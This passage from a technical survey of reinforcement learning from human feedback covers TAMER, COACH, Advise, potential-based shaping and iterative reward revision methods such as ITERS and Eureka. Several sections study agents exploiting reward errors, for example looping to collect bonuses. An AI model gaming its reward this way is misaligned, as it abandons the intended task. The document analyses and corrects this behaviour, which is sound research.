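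Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The Mountain Car tests used models from two trainers. A method succeeded if it beat both TAMER alone and Sarsa(λ) alone, in total reward and in performance at the end. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded in every comparison on both tasks. On cart pole, Q augmentation also succeeded but did significantly worse than those two, and reward shaping made no significant difference, even with the best value of $\beta$ Knox and Stone could find.

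They conclude that judgements help most when they influence the agent's choice of action but not its value estimates. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the cart-pole model. The result is still notable because other researchers usually suggested reward shaping.

In these tests, the trainer had finished before the second agent started. The 2012 paper also introduces a version in which the trainer can step in at any time. This version gives the judgements more weight in situations the trainer has recently judged, and gradually reduces that weight when no new judgements arrive. Action biasing and control sharing both worked in this version too.

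### DQN-TAMER with an unreliable trainer

DQN-TAMER, which keeps separate networks for the task reward and the judgements, is a form of action biasing. It learns $Q$ by a standard method called DQN (deep Q-network) and chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha_q Q(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

Both weights start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ falls by 0.01% at every step, so it halves in about 6,900 steps.

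Arakawa and colleagues tested it with a simulated trainer so they could control how unreliable the feedback was. In an eight-by-eight maze, the trainer labelled a move "good" if it reduced the number of rows and columns between the agent and the goal, and "bad" otherwise. This rule ignores walls, so it sometimes punishes a necessary detour. Feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent was not given these figures and treated all three delays as equally likely.

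- **Late feedback.** When feedback was immediate, adding it to the task reward helped DQN. When it was late, DQN did no better with it than without it. DQN-TAMER still benefited.
- **Missing feedback.** All the agents learned more slowly when the trainer responded less often. Deep TAMER, which had no other source of reward, did particularly badly.
- **Feedback that stops.** The trainer left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward.

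The researchers also had a person train a small robot car in a real maze through facial expressions. A program counted a happy face as "good" and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as "bad". It confused the two about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. The demonstration had no comparison, so it doesn't show how much the errors slowed the car's learning or whether another method would have worked as well.

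### FRESH and the cost of a bonus

FRESH does what Knox and Stone advise against and adds the judgements to the reward. From people's labels, its network predicts the best action in each state and whether a state is good, and the agent learns from

$$r = r_e + 0.2\, r_a + 0.1\, r_s$$

where $r_e$ is the game's own reward. The bonus $r_a$ is 1 if the agent takes the action the network thinks best, $r_s$ is 1 if the agent reaches a state the network thinks good, and both are 0 otherwise or when the network is too unsure.

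Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on two Atari games whose rewards arrive late. In *Bowling*, the points for a strike come only at the end of the next turn, and in *Skiing* the player doesn't learn how many gates they passed until the bottom of the slope. A version of DQN without judgements averaged 70.5 in *Bowling*, less than half FRESH's score. In *Skiing*, FRESH matched a human expert and did better than an agent that only followed the feedback network's advice, so the task reward helped. In *Bowling*, judgements of actions alone worked almost as well as judgements of actions and states together, but judgements of states alone were not enough.

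Early in training, however, agents tended to get stuck repeating themselves to collect the bonus. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next. The penalty works for an agent stuck in one place, but would not catch one that goes round a long loop.

The trainers gave only about one "good" for every five "bad", so too much praise can't explain these loops. They were reviewing recordings, many of them of random play, and may have felt less need to encourage the agent than someone watching it learn. But FRESH turns their labels into bonuses that are never negative, so the reward can contain positive circuits even when the trainer mostly criticises.

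### Shaping that cannot reward a loop

A well-known case of the same problem involved no human judgements at all. Bahrpeyma recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist in 1998 for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. In response, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 what kind of extra reward is always safe. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

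$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent learns from $R + F$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so nearly everything cancels:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the extra reward adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the episode's return. Every policy gets this same amount from a given starting state, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best.

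In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to G, so it is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at G. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing from C earns an extra reward of $0 - (-1) = 1$. Going back to B first earns $-1.8 + 1 = -0.8$ for the step to B, $-0.9 + 2 = 1.1$ for the return to C, and 1 for the final step to G. The discounted total is $-0.8 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 1$, the same as finishing at once. The task reward of −1 per step then makes the detour worse.

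Judgements are hard to turn into potentials because a trainer judges actions, while a potential depends only on the state. One of the eight TAMER+RL methods used the highest predicted judgement in each state, $\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$, but it was not among the four that worked well. This may be because the highest prediction can be the same in every state. In the corridor, if the trainer gives +1 for every step right, the highest prediction is 1 in A, B and C, so the potential doesn't show which way to go. FRESH's judgements of states might suit this approach better, and Xiao and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping as a way to prevent their agent's loops.

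A potential based on judgements would also change as the trainer gave more judgements. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is still safe if each step uses the potentials current at the time, $F_k = \gamma \Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$. Bahrpeyma warns that agents that store and reuse their experience can break this rule. If the algorithm updates an old step's potential for the state the agent entered but not for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel.

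The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change the best policy, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which it changed how much the shaping helped deep reinforcement learning.

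## Changing the policy directly, without a reward model

TAMER and its successors fit a model to the trainer's judgements and let the agent act on the model's predictions. An algorithm can also use each judgement to change the policy directly. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats a judgement as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy's parameters. Advise, the algorithm for policy shaping, treats a judgement as evidence of whether an action is right.

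### How COACH updates the policy

COACH belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected total reward. In the simplest case, the agent has a preference $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}$$

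Many such methods have two parts. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has no critic, because the trainer does that job. After a judgement $f$, it changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta\, \pi$ is the direction that makes the judged action more likely. Dividing by $\pi$ compensates for frequent actions receiving more judgements.

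Suppose the agent in the corridor has a preference of 0 for both directions at B, so it takes each with probability 0.5. It steps right, and the trainer gives +2, which is that step's advantage while the agent wavers. With a step size of 0.1, the preference for right rises by $0.1 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.1$ and the preference for left falls by 0.1. The new probability of stepping right is

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.55$$

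The advantage of stepping right has now fallen to about 1.64. If the trainer's next judgement reflects this, the probability rises to about 0.59. A judgement of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop giving feedback without undoing what the agent has learned.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the judgements equal the advantages on average, the updates lead to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. The same holds if the trainer reports the action values $Q^\pi$ of the current policy, but learning is then less steady. At B these values are −2 for right and −6 for left. A step right would therefore receive a judgement of −2 and become *less* likely, and the agent would improve only because steps left are penalised more.

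A trainer may also want to judge several steps at once. COACH allows this with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

If the agent walks from A through B and C to G and the trainer says "good" only at the end, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives the step at C full weight, the step at B half and the step at A a quarter. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent would learn only about the step at C. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm adds each action to the trace a fixed number of steps late.

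### When the judgements are not advantages

People don't reliably report advantages, as the virtual dog experiment showed, so it matters how COACH handles other kinds of judgement. MacGlashan and colleagues compared it with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated eight-by-five grid, where the agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells to reach a goal. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three kinds of feedback, all given by a program.

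| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor with $\lambda = 0$, reasonable with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct action | Failed because of positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantages | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

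The last row may understate how often TAMER recovers, because this test used a simplified version that added up all the judgements an action had received. Knox and Stone's algorithm instead moves its prediction towards the latest judgement. With a running total, early praise for a middling action still counts in its favour long after the trainer has started judging it bad.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied the same question mathematically. They point out that COACH has no discount factor, so it behaves as if $\gamma = 1$ even when the designer wants later rewards to count for less. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if $4 + 10\gamma > 10$, which means $\gamma > 0.6$. With a discount factor of 0.3, COACH would still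 learn to go left, even though going right is better. They conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy when judgements are rewards or labels. In the abstract they give the same warning for judgements that are advantages, but in their analysis they accept that COACH should converge in that case.

Their alternative, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not fade the trace. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges for rewards, labels and advantages, though possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point (a policy where the gradient vanishes but some nearby policies are better). An unfading trace credits early actions with every later judgement. If those judgements are advantages, this does no harm on average, because the advantages of an agent's own choices average zero. At B, for instance, the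 wavering agent gets +2 half the time and −2 the other half.

The proof for labels scores a correct action as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and assumes that an agent which always acts correctly can keep earning 1 forever. This assumption can fail in practice. In the corridor, for example, reaching G ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing from C earns 1, but repeatedly stepping back to B and returning earns $0.9/(1 - 0.81) \approx 4.7$. E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of the judgements, so it is vulnerable to the same positive circuits as any other algorithm that adds up praise.

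### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose among five movements about 30 times a second using images from a camera. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder:

- **Push–pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
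- **Ball following:** go to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder.

The trainer built up the last two from simpler lessons. For "alternate", the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then learned to do the same with the cylinder. When the trainer put both objects in view, the robot moved between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball and then using the ball to lure it to the cylinder. The trainer gave a +4 at the end, which reinforced the whole approach because its trace faded very slowly. The robot could then approach the cylinder without the ball.

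COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. TAMER learned only the first three. After training with the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. The lure failed because TAMER spread each judgement over only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds of behaviour, too little to cover the whole approach.

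The forgetting has the same cause as the failure with the pink ball, when a single press of the reward button made the robot stop doing what the trainer had just praised. Suppose many rapid presses have trained TAMER to predict 3.1 for staying still, and it predicts 3.0 for driving forward. The robot stays still and the trainer presses once, for +1. TAMER then moves its prediction for staying still towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction falls by 0.21 to 2.89, so the robot drives forward. COACH would make staying still more likely, as it does with any action that is judged positively. A trainer who gradually praises less as the robot improves can therefore cause TAMER to lose behaviour it learned earlier, while COACH keeps it.

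The mechanism is convincing because it follows from the two update rules, but the comparison as a whole is much weaker evidence. The only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which is the habit COACH is designed for. A trainer who always pressed the same number of times might have had less trouble with TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results without scoring them, and designed the robot's image features by hand for these two objects. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly apply to it. To learn whether COACH suits people in general, researchers would need a study like that of Zhang and colleagues, who measured what share of 50 trainers could bring an agent to each score with GUIDE and with Deep TAMER.

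### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to agents that learn from images. Their version, Deep COACH, represents the policy with a neural network. Like Deep TAMER, it starts with an encoder trained without human help, here on 10,000 images, and keeps it fixed. Judgements train only the small layers that turn the encoder's output into action probabilities.

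Deep COACH also reuses judgements. Each time the trainer responds, it stores a window of up to ten steps ending with that judgement, and at every step it learns from 16 windows drawn at random. Because the policy has changed since then, it weights each stored action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. An action taken with probability 0.5 that now has probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1.8.

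This corrects for how often the agent takes an action, but not for a change in what the trainer thinks of it, so old praise can still mislead the agent. Deep COACH therefore needs fewer judgements but loses some of the benefit of interpreting them as advantages.

Its last addition makes the agent respond visibly to its trainer. The agent always takes its most probable action, so that the trainer sees consistent behaviour. The algorithm also pushes the actions' probabilities towards being equal, so that a few judgements are enough to change which action is most probable. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledged that the theory requires the agent to choose at random according to its probabilities, but thought a trainer would find such an agent too hard to follow.

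They tested Deep COACH in the video game *Minecraft*, in a room with a gold block at its centre. One task was to reach the block and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. A simple reward for the second task could easily go wrong, since an agent rewarded for visiting corners can stay in one corner and keep receiving the reward. Two of the researchers trained the agents, and Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 judgements.

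On the first task, Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block consistently, though it needed many judgements before its behaviour began to change. Plain COACH sometimes became so committed to a single action that feedback could no longer change its behaviour. On the second task, only Deep COACH patrolled steadily. Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes turned left and right repeatedly, because its credit windows overlapped and mixed up judgements of opposite turns. Both deep agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few updates, but Deep TAMER sometimes did not recover.

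The researchers ran the first task five times per algorithm and the second three times. They leave tests with inexperienced trainers to future work. Most of their own feedback was negative, whereas most trainers in earlier studies gave mainly praise.

### Wrong judgements

When a trainer presses the wrong button, COACH changes the policy in the wrong direction, and it cannot detect the mistake. Li, Das and Taylor (2024) measured this effect in *CANDERE-COACH* using a program that judged each action against an expert policy and reversed some of its judgements at random. In a pole-balancing task, Deep COACH learned more slowly or ended up performing worse as the share of wrong judgements rose. With unlimited feedback, it still learned when 40% of the judgements were wrong, because the correct ones eventually outweighed them.

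Their own algorithm needs less feedback. It trains a classifier to predict judgements, starting from a small set known to be correct. It then treats the judgements that best fit the classifier's predictions as correct, and reverses some of those that fit worst before the policy learns from them. This worked on three simulated tasks with up to 40% of the judgements wrong. However, Li and colleagues gave the algorithm the share of judgements that were wrong, and they assumed that each action in each state has a single correct judgement that never changes. If a trainer praises a middling action early and punishes it later, the algorithm may treat the punishment as a mistake and reverse it.

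### Policy shaping with Advise

Advise allows for mistakes from the start. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) argued that "right" and "wrong" are statements about the policy, and that converting them into rewards forces the designer to invent numbers the trainer never gave. Advise needs only $C$, the probability that a judgement is correct, and $\Delta$, how many more times the trainer has called the action right than wrong. If the trainer is right 80% of the time, an action with two more "right" than "wrong" judgements has a 0.94 probability of being right, as in the earlier example.

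That calculation considers each action separately. To build a policy, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has exactly one right action in mind for each state. Evidence against one action then counts in favour of the others:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta(s,a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta(s,j)}$$

If the trainer in the corridor has called stepping right correct twice and stepping left wrong once, the probability of stepping right is about 0.98.

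The agent also learns from a task reward, using a version of Q-learning that tracks its uncertainty about each action value to estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's judgements and rescales the results to add up to 1. If experience gives stepping right a 0.4 probability of being best and the trainer's judgements give it 0.94, the combined probability is about 0.91. If further experience lowers the 0.4 to 0.01, the combined probability is only about 0.14. The agent relies on its trainer while it has little experience, and can overrule them later. The designer doesn't have to decide how quickly the judgements should lose their influence, as they do with TAMER+RL.

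### Advise against methods based on reward

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of the TAMER+RL methods in small versions of the games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. A simulated trainer varied in how often it responded and how often it was right. The scores below show how much each method gained over learning from the game alone, as a fraction of the highest possible reward, first for *Pac-Man* and then for *Frogger*. (The paper's own table swaps the settings for the second and third conditions, so the descriptions here follow its text.)

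| Method | Always responds, always right | Always responds, right 55% of the time | Responds 10% of the time, always right | Responds half the time, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
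| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons. Its main strength is that poor feedback hardly hurt it. When the trainer was right only 55% of the time, Advise gave the judgements almost no weight, while the other three methods did worse in *Pac-Man* than an agent with no trainer.

Part of this advantage comes from how the methods were tested. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of $C$, but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They also showed that action biasing works best with large rewards for a reliable trainer and small ones for an unreliable one, so retuning would have narrowed the gap. They reply that a designer would have to retune those methods for every new task as well. In a larger *Frogger* with 33,360 states, the other methods had almost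 no effect at their old settings, while Advise still helped.

In practice nobody knows $C$ exactly. When the trainer was right 80% of the time but the estimate was set to 55%, the judgements were almost useless. Setting it to 100% made the agent learn faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare. The simulated trainer also fitted the assumptions built into Advise, because it made its mistakes at random and never responded late.

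### Human trainers for *Pac-Man*

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who judged moves in recordings of *Pac-Man*. The figure paused after each move to give them time to respond. An agent then learned the game from its score and these judgements, with $C$ set to 0.7. Over 1,000 games, it averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on the other. With a simulated trainer judging the same moves, it averaged 444 and 372, and with no trainer, 426 and 354.

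The researchers had expected people to do worse than the program. But the program marked every way of winning except one as wrong, while people approved of several. Many earlier tests used simulated trainers of this kind, so they may underestimate what human judgements can do. However, Advise's fixed labels are most likely to fail when a learner's progress raises its trainers' standards, and that could not happen here because the volunteers were judging recordings that never changed in response to them.

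The volunteers said nothing after about 30% of moves. Cederborg and colleagues found that treating silence as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even with volunteers they had told that silence would count as disapproval. The recorded moves were better than random play, so approving all of them helped the agent anyway. The result may therefore not carry over to a learner that is still playing badly.

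### What the designer gives up

COACH leaves the robot with only a policy. The designer can watch the robot back away from the ball, but can't look up how highly the trainer valued that compared with standing still. A trainer who changes their mind about one behaviour has to train the robot out of it, because there is no stored score to correct. A new robot with a different body or different actions can't reuse the old policy directly, and if it copies the old robot's behaviour, it will copy the mistakes too.

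Learning also stops when the trainer leaves, unless the agent has a task reward. Ji and Chen note that methods using live feedback typically assume that a person stays involved, which is expensive and tiring. GUIDE's model of the trainer let its agents keep practising alone, and Ji and Chen could later fit a better model to the same ratings.

Some direct methods keep material that a designer could reuse. Advise stores a count for each action the trainer has judged, which a person can read and a second agent can use in the same states, but the counts don't cover states the trainer never judged. Deep COACH keeps its judgements in a buffer, but each one compares an action with the policy at the time, so anyone fitting a reward model to them would have to account for the old policies. The classifier in CANDERE-COACH predicts judgements for new states and actions. Li and colleagues use it only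 to filter out errors, but it could also score another agent's behaviour, which would make it a reward model.

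## Revising the reward function as the agent learns

A designer can correct a reward function when the agent misbehaves, whether a person wrote the function or an algorithm fitted it to judgements. One correction is rarely enough, because the agent behaves differently under the new reward and the trainer then sees something new to object to.

### Why one fit is not enough

The trainer's early judgements cover only what the agent did early in training. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the trainer has never judged, where the reward is only a guess. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with hand-written rewards. A designer makes sure the reward works in the situations they think of, but the agent later meets others, such as a new type of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the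 designer wanted in the original situations, and plan cautiously elsewhere.

Situations that expose a fault in a reward function can look harmless. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving scenes likely to reveal errors in a reward. In one useful scene, the autonomous car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Correcting the reward with these scenes worked better than using random scenes or the ones that looked hardest, although the tests used a program in place of a human designer.

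Trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves, so a model fitted to early praise may keep rewarding behaviour that trainers now find mediocre.

Training makes errors in the reward more harmful. An agent that acts almost at random rarely benefits from an error, but training moves it towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that exploits errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these bonuses and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

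### The revision loop

Most methods for revising a reward follow the same steps:

1. Train the agent on the current reward for a fixed time.
2. Watch what it does, and plot its reward and its success at the task over the course of training.
3. Judge the behaviour.
4. Change the reward by refitting the model, adjusting a weight, adding a term or rewriting the code.
5. Continue training the same agent or start a new one, then return to step 2.

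The designer stops when the trainer has no more objections or the time runs out.

**Length of trial runs.** An agent that has barely started learning does badly under any reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested trial runs of 300, 500 and 800 episodes on KeyCorridor, another grid world with a key and a locked door. The final agents succeeded 49%, 40% and 100% of the time, respectively, though each figure averages only three runs.

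ITERS, a method described below, shows the trainer the episodes that score highest under the current reward. This works well for finding exploits, because an agent that has found one will score well, but poorly for finding rare accidents, which probably score badly and so are never shown.

After the reward function is revised, the same agent can continue training or a new one can start from scratch. Continuing takes less practice, but the agent keeps its old habits and may rarely try the behaviour that the new reward favours. Restarting takes longer but shows whether an agent can learn the task from the new reward alone.

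When revising the reward function, the designer can keep all the old judgements, which works well when they mark faults that will always be faults. If the trainer's standards are rising, the designer can give recent judgements more weight. If the trainer has changed their mind about the goal, the designer can discard the old judgements, but this also throws away ones that are still correct.

Agents that store and reuse experience have a related problem, because each stored step keeps the reward that applied when the agent took it, even after the reward function is revised. The designer can recompute these rewards, but not a person's old judgements. Bahrpeyma, discussing potential-based bonuses, compares recomputing the stored rewards with emptying the store or reweighting its contents. Recomputing makes the rewards consistent with one another, but the agent's target still changes at every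 revision. Emptying the store wastes experience. One compromise is to revise the reward only at set intervals. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best.

### Revising the reward in the corridor

Suppose the trainer in the corridor has praised every step right and ignored every step left. The fitted reward is +1 for a step right and 0 for a step left, and the agent plans ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$.

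After some training, the episodes stop ending, because the agent has found the positive circuit between B and C. Finishing from C earns 1, while turning back once and then finishing earns

$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.71$$

The trainer says "bad" when the agent turns back. The designer lowers the reward for steps left to −0.5 and continues training, but the agent still turns back because that earns 1.21. The trainer says "bad" again and the designer lowers the reward to −1. Turning back now earns 0.71, so the agent finishes.

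| Reward for a step left | Finish from C | Turn back once, then finish | Turn back forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.71 | 4.74 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.53 |

Both judgements were right, but the first correction was too small to change the behaviour. A judgement gives the direction of the change, and the designer has to find its size by retraining or by calculation. Here any penalty above 0.71 would have been enough.

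The designer could not have found the fault from the reward curve alone, because the curve rises as the agent gets worse. If each episode stops after 20 steps, an agent that loops collects 11 points from A under the original reward, while one that walks straight to G collects 3.

The example also shows the danger of discarding old judgements. If the designer had refitted the reward function using only the latest "bad", the reward would be −1 for turning back at C and 0 for everything else. The agent could then wander between A and B forever without penalty, because the reward function would no longer include the praise that drew the agent towards G.

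### ITERS: marking bad behaviour and explaining it

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITERS, a method that automates this kind of correction. It starts from a reward that may be wrong and learns a penalty from the trainer's objections. ITERS is designed for cases where the trainer and the task reward conflict, whereas most earlier methods assumed that they agreed and used judgements to speed up learning.

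The trainer judges stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. Gajcin and colleagues point out that it is hard to say whether one small change of speed is right for a car, but easy to see that it has been speeding up dangerously for several seconds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps.
2. The trainer sees its ten highest-scoring episodes and marks where any bad behaviour starts and ends.
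3. The trainer explains each mark by naming the feature that mattered (such as speed), the actions that mattered (such as steering), or a rule (such as "more than five orders in a week").
4. The algorithm makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping the parts named in the explanation and randomising the rest.
5. A neural network learns to predict how many times the trainer has marked behaviour like this.
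6. Training continues with the prediction as a penalty.

Explanations let the network learn from fewer marks. If a trainer marks a stretch of driving without comment, the network gets no information about whether they objected to the lane changes, the speed or the position of the car behind. If the trainer gives the lane position as the reason, the variations of that stretch keep the lane position and change everything else, so the network learns to ignore the other features.

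After step $t$, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda R_s(\text{the last few steps})$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward, $R_s$ is the predicted number of marks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign, but describes the term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so it has to be subtracted.) ITERS never discards a mark. If the agent carries on and the trainer marks the same behaviour again, the penalty grows, just as the penalty in the corridor grew from 0.5 to 1.

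### What ITERS achieved

The researchers tested ITERS on three tasks, each with an incomplete reward function. In a five-by-five grid, moving forward lost the agent 1 point and turning carried no penalty, so the agent turned on the spot instead of going to the goal. In a highway simulation, the car lost no reward for weaving between lanes. In a stock-keeping task, the reward left out the cost of deliveries, so the agent could order any number of times without penalty.

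| Task | What counted as bad | Explanation | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Four turns in a row | The turning actions | 3 |
| Highway | More than two lane changes in five steps | The car's lane position | 123.33 |
| Stock | More than five orders in a week | A rule counting orders | 4.34 |

With the best value of $\lambda$, the agents in the grid and stock tasks eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. The highway agent changed lanes as rarely as one trained on the correct reward. It needed far more marks than the other two because its states are continuous and there are many ways to weave through traffic.

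The results depended on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. In the grid, $\lambda = 0.1$ worked best. Lower values were too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds, and 0.2 was slower, perhaps because the penalty also spread to good actions. On the highway, $\lambda = 2$ was enough but 1 was not. The researchers chose these values by trying several and comparing the results with the correct reward. A designer who needs ITERS does not have the correct reward, so they could not make this comparison.

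A program supplied all the marks and explanations in these tests. It caught every fault in the episodes it checked, and its explanations were always exactly right. People would probably mark less consistently, and might struggle to name the cause of something that looks wrong. Three marks is therefore a best case for the grid, and 123 marks would be a lot to ask of a person. The penalty depends on several past steps, but the grid agent observes only its current position, its direction and the goal, so it can't tell whether it is about to make its second turn in a row or its fourth. This may be another reason good actions were penalised.

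### How experts revise rewards by hand

Designers had been revising rewards for years without such tools. Knox and colleagues asked autonomous driving researchers how they had arrived at their published reward functions. All eight groups that described their process had used trial and error, adjusting weights or features until the agent learned an acceptable policy. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. The other nine gave the final reward but not all the settings it was tuned for.

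Booth and colleagues (2023) found that experts fit their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. According to *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), the same study found that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report having used suboptimal rewards.

Trial and error leads to this overfitting because the designer keeps a change if the agent then behaves better, and the agent's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.5 is enough at $\gamma = 0.8$, so a designer who trained with that discount factor would stop there. If a colleague uses the same reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loops again, because the penalty was tuned to the first setting. It is therefore worth retraining with a different discount factor or algorithm before accepting a revised reward.

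### Language models that rewrite the reward

A language model can rewrite the reward, so the person only has to comment on the agent's behaviour. Three well-known methods differ in what they require of the person, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes them as variants of a single loop.

*Eureka* gives a language model a task description and the simulation's source code. The model writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then gives the model a record of how each component of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

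A person can also give Eureka feedback to guide the revisions, but normally a program does all the judging. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, note that somebody still has to define good performance by writing the task score that the program uses.

In the interactive version of *Text2Reward*, a person watches videos of the trained agent and types comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward code. This version has no score for ranking rewards, so the person decides what to change and when to stop.

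*REvolve* uses human comparisons instead, for tasks such as driving where good behaviour is hard to measure. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better driver, and REvolve turns their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It keeps several groups of reward programs. A language model writes new programs by altering one or combining two, and its instructions include people's written criticisms. A new program joins its group only if it rates at least as high as the group's average. Because REvolve keeps many programs, a program with one useful feature can survive even if another currently performs better.

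### M3HF: comments that become reward terms

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human comments to train several agents at once. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, three chefs had to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. The task reward was 200 for a correct salad, with small rewards and penalties along the way, so the agents could practise for a long time without learning to cooperate.

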